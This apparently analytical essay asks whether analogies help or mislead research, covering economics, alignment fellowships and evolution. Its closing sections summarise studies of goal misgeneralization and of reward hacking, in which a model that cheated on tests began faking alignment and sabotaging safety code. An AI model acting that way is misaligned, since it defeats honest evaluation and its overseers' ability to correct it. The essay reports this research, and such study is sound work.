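A community can also settle on the wrong idea even when all its members respond sensibly to the evidence. Kevin Zollman's example is the peptic ulcer. Some early researchers thought bacteria caused ulcers, but most gave up the idea after a large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in the stomach. Researchers returned to it only in the 1980s, when it turned out to be largely right.

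Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works half the time, but don't yet know that a new one works 60 per cent of the time. The new treatment has about a one-in-six chance of working at most four times in its first ten trials. If all the doctors hear of such a result and go back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. But if three groups each run ten trials before they hear from one another, the chance that all three get such a poor result is only about 1 in 200.

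Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied a computer model of this situation. Each simulated scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. Zollman found that a group could be more likely to reach the right answer if its members shared fewer results, because some of them would keep testing the method that looked worse. Strong initial opinions had the same benefit. But the disagreement must eventually end. Concept Cartography's glossary entry on *transient diversity* repeats his warning that limited information and extreme opinions together make the diversity "too stable", so that the group does worse than with either alone.

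Sarita Rosenstock and her co-authors questioned the advice to share less in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that the benefit of sharing less depended on the model's settings. A real community can seldom tell which settings describe it, so they doubted that it could use the advice. They were more confident that temporary diversity helps, a finding that holds across many models.

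A group can also keep some variety through how its members copy one another. In the models that Jingyi Wu describes in *Better than Best*, groups whose members always copy the best available solution may get stuck with a mediocre one. They can do better in the long run if members copy any solution that improves on their own, because the group then examines more possibilities before it settles. But Wu and Cailin O'Connor point out in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* that whatever preserves alternatives can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

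All of these models simplify heavily. A speculative analogy does not have a fixed success rate that repeated trials reveal, and its supporters can change it as they go. But real fields, like the modeled ones, are probably in more danger when everybody drops the alternatives at the same time.

### Crowded fields

A settled framing may be harder to replace in a larger field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers from many fields. According to a summary of their results in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, as a field publishes more, each new paper tends to receive a smaller share of its citations, and researchers find it harder to challenge the established canon. The number of papers in most disciplines has grown about sixteenfold in fifty years.

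Chu and Evans's results suggest that a poor framing is harder to replace in a larger field, where it also wastes more people's time. But they did not study analogies in particular, and slow turnover does not show that the canon is wrong, since researchers may keep citing the same work because it is right.

Established knowledge can hold back even people who read widely. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* makes the related point that what scientists already know affects which problems they notice and think they can solve, and so limits what they do next.

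### Did physics hold economics back?

In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the economist and historian Philip Mirowski argued that the founders of neoclassical economics had taken their mathematics from nineteenth-century energy physics, and that economists had been locked into the analogy, and suffered for it, ever since. Neoclassical economics dates from the 1870s and is still the dominant approach. It explains prices by assuming that people choose whichever option they can afford that gives them the most utility, or satisfaction.

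Hands (1992), in *More Light and Less Heat*, sets out the claim and tests parts of it. The potential energy of a ball on a hillside depends on its position, and the force on the ball depends on how steeply that energy changes from place to place. According to Mirowski, the early neoclassical economists replaced energy with utility, position with the quantities of goods a person has, and force with price. In symbols, if U is utility and xᵢ is the quantity of good i, then

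price of good i = ∂U/∂xᵢ

so a good's price is the extra utility that a little more of it would bring. Mirowski called this a "brazen daylight robbery" of physics. He thought its authors wanted the prestige of the physical sciences but had only a rudimentary knowledge of physics themselves.

The trouble is that potential energy has properties that utility probably lacks:

| Property of potential energy | What it would mean for utility |
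|---|---|
| It does not depend on the route taken | The order in which people consume things makes no difference |
| Movements are reversible | Consuming something never changes a person's tastes |
| Potential and kinetic energy add up to a constant | Utility and income add up to a constant, although they have different units |

People do learn to like olives by eating them, and nobody knows how to add satisfaction to dollars. Mirowski argued that economists mostly ignored such problems. On his account, the analogy left them unable to explain why preferences change and kept them from using later physics, such as quantum mechanics and relativity.

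Hands thinks Mirowski is right about the history and adds evidence of his own. Economists often want to work back from what people buy to the utility function behind it. To do this, they need a fairly weak symmetry condition, which Paul Samuelson stated in 1950. Suppose the price of tea rises and the buyer receives enough money to make up for it. The effect on her demand for coffee must then equal the effect that the same rise in the price of coffee would have on her demand for tea.

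To make prices behave fully like forces, economists would need a stronger condition. If pᵢ is the price at which people would buy given quantities of every good, then

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ

for every pair of goods. This implies, among other things, that all goods have the same income elasticity. Somebody whose income rose by a tenth would have to buy a tenth more of everything, from salt to holidays.

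Economists couldn't assume anything so clearly false, but Hands argues that they kept looking for the results it would have given them. Samuelson, for instance, hoped for a general link, which he called the correspondence principle, between whether prices settle down after a disturbance and which way they move when conditions change. It holds only in special cases. Later economists found that the usual assumptions about individuals put almost no restrictions on total demand in a market, so an economy may have several equilibria or unstable ones. Neither problem would arise under the stronger condition. If Hands is right, the analogy influenced what economists tried to prove long after its founders had died.

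Hands disagrees with Mirowski about how much harm the energy metaphor did to neoclassical economics. Mirowski would say that it "dominated" the field, whereas Hands would say only that it "influenced" it. Economists also had Adam Smith's invisible hand, a commitment to explaining markets by the actions of individuals, and at least casual evidence about how markets behave. These influences sometimes conflicted. Hands quotes Donald McCloskey's complaint that critics confuse neoclassical economics with Samuelson's enthusiasm for maximisation. For McCloskey, the core of neoclassical economics is the much older idea that self-interested behaviour, held in check by competition, has important social effects.

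Other economists and historians were also divided. Walker (1991), in *Economics as Social Physics*, called Mirowski's theses untenable and objected that they omitted many features of neoclassical theory. *Non-natural Social Science*, edited by de Marchi (1993), contains a wide range of replies. Avi Cohen agreed that physics helped explain a dispute over the theory of capital, but thought Mirowski had greatly overstated the damage from the missing conservation principle. A. W. Coats found the account suggestive rather than persuasive because it left out so much economics. Margaret Schabas saw nothing wrong with fair exchanges between physics and economics, and thought there should be more of them.

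The physicist Philip Anderson, who reviewed Mirowski's book in *Physics Today* (1991), disliked its treatment of physics but thought it was on firmer ground with economics. Anderson had worked with economists at the Santa Fe Institute. He reported that those who had built neoclassical theory were often the most worried about its weaknesses and the most eager to model things it left out, such as preferences that depend on history. Even if the analogy had constrained their work, they were aware of its limits.

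It is also hard to say what economics would have been like without physics. Mirowski noted that Carl Menger, one of the founders of the new approach, did not use the analogy. Some of the central ideas would therefore probably have appeared anyway, so physics deserves less credit and less blame for them. Mirowski told Hands in *JHET Interviews* (2025) that his thesis grew out of his early work on economic history, which had persuaded him that markets do not operate by timeless principles. If that is his real objection, it applies to almost any general mathematical theory of markets, wherever the mathematics came from.

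Samuelson had already said in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), that nothing was "more pathetic" than an economist trying to force analogies between the concepts of physics and economics. As a referee, he had read many dreary papers that looked for an economic counterpart of entropy, and he regarded the "law of conservation of purchasing power" as nonsense.

Yet in the same lecture he used Le Chatelier's principle from thermodynamics. A balloon shrinks less under pressure if insulation keeps the heat in than if the balloon can return to room temperature. Similarly, when wages rise, a firm cuts its workforce by less, or at most by the same amount, if its land is fixed than if it can adjust its land too. This holds whether land and labour are substitutes or work best together.

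The firm maximises profit and the gas maximises entropy, so the same mathematics of maxima applies to both, even if wages are not a kind of pressure. Samuelson got the idea from his teacher Edwin Bidwell Wilson, who had remarked that the link between pressure and volume was really a theorem about curved surfaces. Like the physicists who used the drop model, Samuelson borrowed a method that suited his problem and ignored the rest of the comparison.

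Mirowski is probably right that the energy analogy influenced which questions economists asked, and Hands's two examples show that some of them spent years seeking results that the analogy suggested but could not provide. But economists also got useful mathematics from it. Nobody has shown that they lost more than they gained, which would be necessary to call the analogy misleading.

### Whether trying many analogies protects a field

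A defender of speculative analogies can reply that most of them never spread widely enough to do this kind of damage. An analogy that one person drops after a month has a q of nearly zero. Lock-in requires many people to adopt a framing, and a field can have only a few framings that everybody uses. So trying a hundred analogies instead of ten need not make lock-in ten times as likely.

The history of scientific vocabulary provides some support for this. In *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015) followed scientific concepts through a huge collection of English texts from 1800 to 2008. They found that a concept whose early use rose even slightly above a threshold could last much longer than one that stayed below it. In the model they built to explain this, concepts that spread slowly but widely tended to have more "innate strength" than those that spread fast and widely.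 Innate strength is a quantity in the model and does not measure truth, but the result suggests that rapid popularity is a poor reason to trust an analogy.

Pursuing many analogies may even reduce the danger that a bad one holds a field back. If a field will settle on one framing anyway, it is more likely to find a good one if its researchers have tried several. They can also notice what one analogy leaves out by comparing it with another, as economists could when the invisible hand and the energy metaphor suggested different conclusions. Zollman's model supports this, provided researchers eventually compare their results and drop the weaker options.

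This reply fails if people choose analogies because they are catchy. If 2 per cent of speculative analogies are both catchy and misleading, a field that considers five has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting at least one, and a field that considers a hundred has an 87 per cent chance. The extra candidates help researchers who choose by results, but make a bad choice more likely if researchers choose whatever is easiest to remember and explain.

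Variety also fails to protect a field if the analogies are not really different. Ten analogies drawn from the same source may share the same mistake, and a small field in which everyone has the same teachers and funders may drop its alternatives all at once. Once thousands of people have learned one framing, a rival that appears later has to compete for attention in the way Chu and Evans describe, so variety protects a field best if researchers are seriously working on the alternatives before one of them becomes standard.

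### Two safeguards

Researchers can state in advance where they expect a comparison to break down. Those who compared utility to energy could have said that both involve maximising something, but that nothing in economics corresponds to conserved energy. Anyone proposing the stronger symmetry condition would then have had to justify it. Samuelson made roughly this kind of statement in his lecture, a century after the borrowing began.

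If this work takes a day for each of the 6.7 analogies that researchers develop in the example of the hundred, it takes about a third of a researcher-month in total. It would be worth doing if it took even a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of losing 500 researcher-months to a lock-in.

But a written warning may not be enough. Jansson and Smith's designers repeated features they had been told to avoid, and few of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's readers noticed that a metaphor had affected them. People who have worked with an analogy for years are probably not the best judges of whether they are overusing it. The warning is more likely to help if someone else checks later work against it.

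The other safeguard is to replace borrowed names with descriptive ones. Writing that "crime rose by a fifth in three years" gives readers less to misapply than calling crime a virus. But the evidence that this changes people's judgement is weak, since Steen and his co-authors found no difference between reports with and without the metaphor.

The history of economics gives another reason for doubt. If Mirowski is right, economists took on the assumptions of physics when they borrowed its equations, and calling the quantity "utility" instead of "energy" only made those assumptions harder to see. Researchers who rename a borrowed idea should therefore record where it came from, so that others can check which assumptions came with it.

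Renaming too early also has a drawback, because a borrowed name reminds people of methods they could still try. Renaming makes more sense after researchers have worked out which parts of the comparison hold, but before the term gets into textbooks. Even then, teachers can use the analogy. They might do better to describe the system in plain terms before introducing the comparison, because the beast and virus metaphors affected what people chose to investigate only when they came at the start of the report.

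## What have alignment programmes built on analogies produced?

Two programmes were started in 2022 to bring unfamiliar ideas into alignment research. The PIBBSS fellowship was for scholars from other disciplines, and Refine, which Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, was for people who could invent their own research agendas. Their organisers later published accounts of how the programmes went, which give a rough test of whether ideas that mostly fail are worth pursuing.

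### The design of the PIBBSS fellowship

Somebody has to understand both sides of an analogy to use it well. The fellowship's organisers thought that few alignment researchers had time to master a second field, and that experts in other fields had little reason to learn about alignment. They therefore asked alignment researchers to propose comparisons they wanted to explore, and recruited fellows who knew the fields those comparisons drew on.

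One of the sample projects started from ecology. Tropical rainforests have abundant energy and very many species, and many of the organisms there feed in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, but several of them find food more flexibly and intelligently. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will consist of general agents or many specialised services, and the project was about whether abundant computing power favours specialists, as abundant energy seems to. The first question was whether the ecological pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas. This would be a good first check, because there is nothing to carry over to AI if the pattern fails in nature.

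Before the first fellowship, the organisers listed what could go wrong. They worried that shallow analogies would be hard to spot early, and that most research across disciplines might fail because of misunderstandings.

Their safeguards depended heavily on the mentors. Biologists could object when a comparison got the biology wrong, and mentors when it got the AI wrong. The organisers also treated a mentor's willingness to spend time on a project as a rough measure of its value. But a mentor who has proposed an analogy is not the most impartial judge of whether it is shallow. The twelve-week fellowship is in effect a first look, and the organisers expected the time limit to encourage exploration.

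### Results of the fellowship since 2022

The organisers accepted 20 of the 121 people who applied to the first summer fellowship. Most had a background in physics, neuroscience, biology or philosophy, and only four had any technical experience of AI risk. The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. Their examples included studies of how brains shape their own rewards and how easily future AI systems could corrupt people's thinking. They also counted three to five lasting collaborations. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

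The organisers were less happy that other people could read so little of this progress. They suspected that fellows with academic careers held their work back for papers instead of posting it quickly. One reader asked why the review did not link to the research it praised. The organisers replied that some fellows had submitted papers, some were still working, and some had only meant to inform their mentor's research. They had also decided not to discuss individual projects in public, though they offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators. As a result, other researchers could not learn from the review which analogies had failed, or why.

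The review suggests that borrowing was hardest in projects that tried to apply other sciences to the way developers train current AI. About half of the projects concerned the theory of agents, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists already ask similar questions in similar words, so the fellows had less to translate. The projects on training current AI had more uneven results, and mentors were less excited about them. Fellows on these projects had to develop a new vocabulary before they could transfer anything, and most of those who succeeded already knew some machine learning.

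The liquid drop model has a similar history. The physicists who made that analogy work knew a great deal about nuclei and needed only a little of the physics of drops. If that is typical, teaching an AI researcher the useful part of biology may be more effective than teaching a biologist enough about AI.

The second fellowship, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. In *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić say they were considerably more excited about its research than about the first year's. Fellows now had to write three reports on their goals and progress, including a "pre-mortem" on how the project might fail, and present their work at a public symposium. They also had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the first year's fellows. The better results may be due more to more experienced fellows and firmer deadlines than to better analogies.

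In the final survey that Ammann and Nešić quote, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The fellow added that some might not translate into anything useful. Reporting a failed analogy can save other people time, although naming the methods would have saved them more.

The third fellowship, in 2024, had 12 fellows, who worked mostly in London. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. One mentor praised a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers step by step. That is a respectable result for somebody new to a field, but the case for speculative analogies depends on a few results that are far better.

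Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 that year. He helps run MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under established mentors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he writes that some of the research it supports is unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects. He worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability when the field needed a place for "weird ideas". A member of PIBBSS replied that developing new conceptual frames was still its central aim. However, in their review of 2024, the organisers noted that fellows were working more on present-day AI systems and promised a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

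Kidd also urged PIBBSS to publish how it chooses applicants and research topics, so that others could criticise the process. Clem von Stengel, who directed the 2024 fellowship and posts as clem_acs, agreed that this was important and said PIBBSS did not do it very well.

The organisation has since changed its name to Principles of Intelligence. It held its latest summer fellowship in London in 2026 and is preparing one for about 20 researchers that will start in Cape Town in November. Others have adopted the format. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship in Cape Town that used the PIBBSS method.

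By mid-2026 the original programme had more than 73 alumni, and it advertises that some of them have taken jobs at AI companies, universities and the British government's AI institute. These jobs suggest that the fellowship is good at recruiting people. They are much weaker evidence that the analogies are useful, since someone can drop an analogy after a summer and still have a successful career in alignment.

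Principles of Intelligence has also advertised two-year posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, on topics that include applying methods from statistical physics to neural networks. Two years is a more realistic period than twelve weeks for finding out whether a method works in a new field.

### Refine's search for new agendas

Shimi set out the plan for his programme, Refine, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that new researchers usually learn to see alignment as their mentors do, which makes it hard for them to try anything very different. Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would comment on any approach without steering people towards his own topic.

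The programme ran from August to October 2022. The five participants were to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. They would then spend ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing their weaknesses, and either developing each idea or writing it up and moving on. Shimi did not require them to use analogies, but he wanted people with "weird and different ideas", and the programme tested the argument from his essay on productive mistakes.

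A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi reviewed its results in *What I Learned Running Refine*. He had wanted to produce researchers with "radically different agendas", and he scored the results as 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out a research bet, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt a need to learn more before working on alignment directly.

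Shimi still thought Refine had done some good. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and some excited him. Several established researchers told him that participants understood the alignment problem deeply, though others were critical. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions eventually.

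Shimi blamed the missed target partly on recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and discussion groups, communities that many alignment researchers already came from, so he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. The PIBBSS organisers, who were looking for people from outside the field, had also struggled to attract social scientists in 2022. Shimi also thought that each participant fell short on at least one trait that independent research requires, and that he should have made them look for holes in theories of alignment much earlier.

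Shimi decided not to run Refine again. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, and MATS was already training new researchers. He also thought that his own research on how to tackle alignment was more neglected than running programmes. By then he doubted the programme's aim as well, writing that training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem. His decision shows that creating the conditions for many ideas can take a lot of a researcher's time, though it doesn't refute his earlier argument for trying them.

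In a later online discussion, someone who had talked to Shimi about Refine called the verdict a bit harsh. They argued that even a perfectly run programme would probably produce very few new directions, that most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches, and that Refine had been much too short. Another commenter preferred to ask whether established researchers thought people were well on the way to promising new directions.

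These replies are reasonable, but they make the bet harder to test. If supporters expect a very low success rate, a programme that produces nothing new has done about as well as they predicted.

### What the counts can show

It would be a mistake to conclude that PIBBSS succeeded up to half the time and Refine never did. The two programmes measured different things, and so did AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026 whose organisers wanted participants to look for better ways of framing the alignment problem:

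| Programme | Participants | Measure | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 | Interesting progress on a promising research programme | At least 6–10 people | Organisers |
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | A radically different research agenda | 0 people | Founder |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | 12 | Quality of the outcome | At least 7 out of 10 from six of eight mentors | Mentors |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 | Willingness to recommend the seminar | 9.1 out of 10 on average | Participants |

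The PIBBSS organisers might well have counted the two Refine participants with their own research bets as making interesting progress. If the organisers had counted only radically different agendas, their own total for 2022 might have been close to zero.

All of the judges were insiders. The PIBBSS organisers were applying for money to run the fellowship again when they published their first review. Shimi was closing his programme, so he had less reason to be generous. Conjecture had arranged for five established researchers, including Steve Byrnes and John Wentworth, to assess the work of at least some participants, but the published score was Shimi's own. Outsiders may not find such speculative research easier to judge. Kidd admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate it and would rather rely on experts.

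Even with perfect judges, the numbers are too small to settle much. Suppose each Refine participant independently had a chance p of developing a radically different agenda. The chance that all five would fail is

(1 − p)⁵

A programme with a true success rate of 45 per cent would score 0 out of 5 about 5 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a score of 0 out of 5 therefore rules out only success rates above about 45 per cent, which nobody expected. A programme with a true rate of 2 per cent would get the same score about 90 per cent of the time.

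Bringing the upper limit on the success rate down to 2 per cent would take 149 failures in a row, or 30 cohorts the size of Refine's. Even if all 73 PIBBSS alumni had failed by Shimi's standard, the limit would still be about 4 per cent. In the earlier example of a hundred analogies, a programme with a first look could break even at a success rate between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent. Neither programme has had enough participants to show whether its success rate is above or below such a threshold.

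The more favourable PIBBSS figures are uncertain too. If 6 of 20 fellows succeeded, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 12 to 54 per cent, and if 10 did, it is about 27 to 73 per cent. These ranges assume that the fellows' results were independent, but fellows shared organisers, retreats and sometimes mentors.

A count of successes also leaves out how much each one is worth. Twenty fellows working for three months use 60 researcher-months, not including the time of mentors and organisers. If ten of them each produce something worth two researcher-months, the return is 20 researcher-months. If instead one fellow finds an analogy worth 200 researcher-months, as in the earlier example, the return is ten times as large. An organiser who counted instances of interesting progress would report ten successes in the first scenario and one in the second.

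Timing makes this worse, because novel papers can take years to show their value and Shimi reviewed Refine within weeks. The AFFINE organisers think that short programmes push newcomers to adopt an existing view of the problem, because that is the quickest way to produce something. They told participants not to aim for anything they could make much progress on in a month. PIBBSS drew nearly the opposite lesson from its first year and added reports and a symposium.

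AFFINE's approach gives unusual ideas more time, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge. A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, though the organisers warned against taking such numbers seriously. Participants might have given the same rating if they had come away with an exciting but misleading framing.

### Whether the analogy generated the result or only named it

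Examining individual pieces of research may be more informative than counting people. For each one, we can ask whether the analogy *generated* the result, by supplying a question, method or prediction the researchers needed, or only *named* it. The physics of drops gave nuclear physicists an equation for surface energy, whereas Galileo, on Norton's reading, could have explained his lunar mountains just as well without mentioning sunrise on Earth.

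Kidd highlighted three pieces of research from PIBBSS's record, none of which depends much on a speculative analogy. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed using tort law to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Tort law applies to developers literally, because they are companies that can harm people. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with certain desirable properties and worked out which of those properties are mathematically incompatible, which did not require comparing AI with any natural system.

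Adam Shai's highlight is closer to a borrowed method than an analogy. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, describes what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process. Shai and his collaborators used it to predict a geometric pattern inside small neural networks, and then found the pattern. A network trained to predict sequences is a predictor, so they were applying a general theory to a new case, not guessing that two different things might be alike.

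Similarly, Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, did a project in 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that the features do not occur independently and that a few combinations are far more common than the rest. The organisers credited his scientific training for the rigour of the work, but the result involves no comparison with biology.

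These cases support recruiting people with unfamiliar skills much more than they support pursuing speculative analogies. A programme that counts successful recruitment and successful analogies as the same kind of success will overestimate how often analogies work.

Other fellows did rely on a comparison. Ammann and Nešić describe a 2023 project by Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. He tested whether groups of language models could do things that a single, more powerful model could not. He got the question and some idea of what to look for from his work on ants, although someone watching several AI agents work together might have asked the same question.

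In 2024, Aron Vallinder tested whether language models develop cooperation through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. He could adapt an existing experiment because researchers had already studied how this kind of cooperation spreads in human societies. The test would be useful even if the analogy failed, because it would show that models don't cooperate in this way. A conference on multi-agent systems accepted the work as an extended abstract.

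Among established alignment researchers, Byrnes probably relies most heavily on a single source of analogy, the human brain. He taught himself neuroscience for his research, which few of his colleagues have had time to do. In his account, large parts of the brain learn almost everything during life, while others, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply built-in drives that steer the learning. He asks what would happen if engineers built an AI this way, and what could replace the drives that make people care about each other.

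These questions clearly came from the brain comparison, because their details come from neuroscience. But Byrnes uses the comparison almost literally, since he thinks the first AI with human-level general abilities may work like a brain. His research could be very valuable if he is right, though much of it may not apply if developers reach that level with systems that learn differently. Nobody can yet test most of his conclusions on the kind of AI they describe, so it is too early to say whether this analogy is one of the rare large successes.

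Wentworth's work on abstraction is harder to classify. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room can learn nearly everything about it that could affect them from its temperature and pressure. Wentworth suspects that much of the world is similar, in that most details matter only nearby and a short summary captures what matters farther away. If so, people and AI systems might arrive at the same summaries, which would make it easier to find human concepts inside an AI.

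The gas example seems to have helped generate this idea. Wentworth usually looks for what examples from several fields have in common, and his other examples of abstraction include logic gates and street maps. This makes him less likely to build a peculiarity of gases into the idea. One of his results, the telephone theorem, is roughly that information passing through a long chain of intermediaries either gets through intact or is eventually lost. The theorem is named after the children's game, but its proof uses probability theory and does not depend on the game or the gas.

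Neither can show that AI systems use the same abstractions as people. Researchers have to examine AI systems to find that out. Ammann and Nešić also list a project by Aysja Johnson that drew on biology instead. She argued that some abstractions are natural because they take less energy for an organism to use. If she is right, there is reason to expect living things to share abstractions, but an AI spends energy differently and might use other ones.

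The analogy with vaccination mostly just supplied the name for inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced in 2025. When training examples contain behaviour that developers do not want, such as cheating on programming tests, the developers add an instruction to those examples that asks for the behaviour. The trained model is then less likely to misbehave when people use it without the instruction.

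Inoculation prompting resembles vaccination in that a controlled exposure prevents trouble later, but a vaccine works by teaching the immune system to recognise an invader. Inoculation prompting is usually explained differently: the instruction requests the bad behaviour and so already accounts for it, which leaves less pressure for training to change how the model behaves in general. Earlier in 2025, researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated ways, but not if the requests said the code was for a computer security class. Their experiment points to the method much more directly than anything in immunology does.

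The name could mislead people, because a model trained this way may still misbehave if someone gives it the original instruction, whereas a vaccinated person is better protected when exposed to the disease again.

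## Has the comparison with evolution helped or misled alignment research?

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people use contraception, and hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Some alignment researchers take this as a warning that training AI systems to score well on some objective may produce systems that pursue something else. Researchers have discussed this comparison since at least 2016, long enough for it to have influenced their experiments and vocabulary.

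### From natural selection to inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the comparison its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

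Training a neural network is also a search, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. Most trained networks, like the bottle cap, don't run a search themselves, but training could produce one that does, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, its objective the *mesa-objective*, and the objective used in training the *base objective*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

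"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats evolution as the search that produces the optimizer and genetic fitness as the base objective. Plants only follow inherited responses. Human brains make plans, so they are mesa-optimizers, but people seldom plan for genetic fitness. Someone who decides not to have children can use all of their intelligence to carry out that decision.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain the problem without biology. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will get the same score. If the doors are then painted blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second agent will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of a door.

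In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the analogy "evocative" and "to some extent, an existence proof", but does not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The paper also drops an older term, "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too human. It uses the analogy to explain a question, and an analogy can be much looser for that purpose than for predicting what AI will do.

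### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) reported the first experiments on the problem. The experiments used reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that has led to reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They think this could be more dangerous than an agent that gets stuck.

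The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

The experimenters then examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the experimenters let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept running right all 114 times it got there. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. They found this by examining the algorithm, and the comparison with evolution gave them little reason to expect it.

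The next step, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), relied even less on evolution. It defined the problem without assuming that a system searches for anything or represents a goal internally. A system meets the definition if, in a new setting, it has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits an unintended one.

In one case, they asked the language model Gopher to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. They gave it ten examples, each with two unknowns, in which the model asked for the missing values before answering. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked a question: "What's 6?" In another case, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route, the agent kept following, although it could observe that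 it was losing reward.

Other researchers have used the coin experiment to test possible solutions. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the intended goal after it continued learning in the changed levels without any information about reward.

The comparison with evolution helped prompt these experiments by suggesting the question they tested, rather than only naming their results. Langosco and colleagues use it to explain why agents learn substitutes for the intended goal. People care about food and love, which are easier to pursue than a large number of descendants. One of their maze experiments implements a proposal by Hubinger, who also advised them. In another, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, much like the imagined agent that preferred red things to doors.

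But machine-learning researchers would probably have found the behaviour anyway. They already knew that image classifiers rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. An agent that goes to the right instead of looking for a coin has learned a similar shortcut. Singh and colleagues had also compared reinforcement learning with evolution in 2010 and noted that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true objective if it trains on a substitute, so substitutes are not always a problem.

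Without the alignment researchers, others might have taken longer to distinguish an agent that breaks down from one that competently does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues say that earlier work on generalisation had mostly missed this distinction, and that Hubinger and colleagues were perhaps among the first to make it explicit. The analogy probably helped mainly by leading researchers to a useful question sooner. In the break-even rule, V would then be the value of the time saved, which is much less than the value of everything the experiments found.

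### Cheating that spreads

The comparison seems to have contributed less to recent findings on how bad behaviour spreads. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. For example, a model might make a program's tests appear to pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained, such as pretending to be aligned and sabotaging code for safety research. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced this spread.

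Inner alignment is about systems that learn the wrong goal even when the objective is right. In Anthropic's study, the objective was faulty because it rewarded cheating. The surprising result was that learning one bad behaviour led to others. Natural selection offers no obvious reason to expect this. A more plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing, in which people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways. The earlier experiment in which training on insecure code led to unrelated bad behaviour is much closer to this study than anything in evolutionary biology.

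### Who designs the learning algorithm

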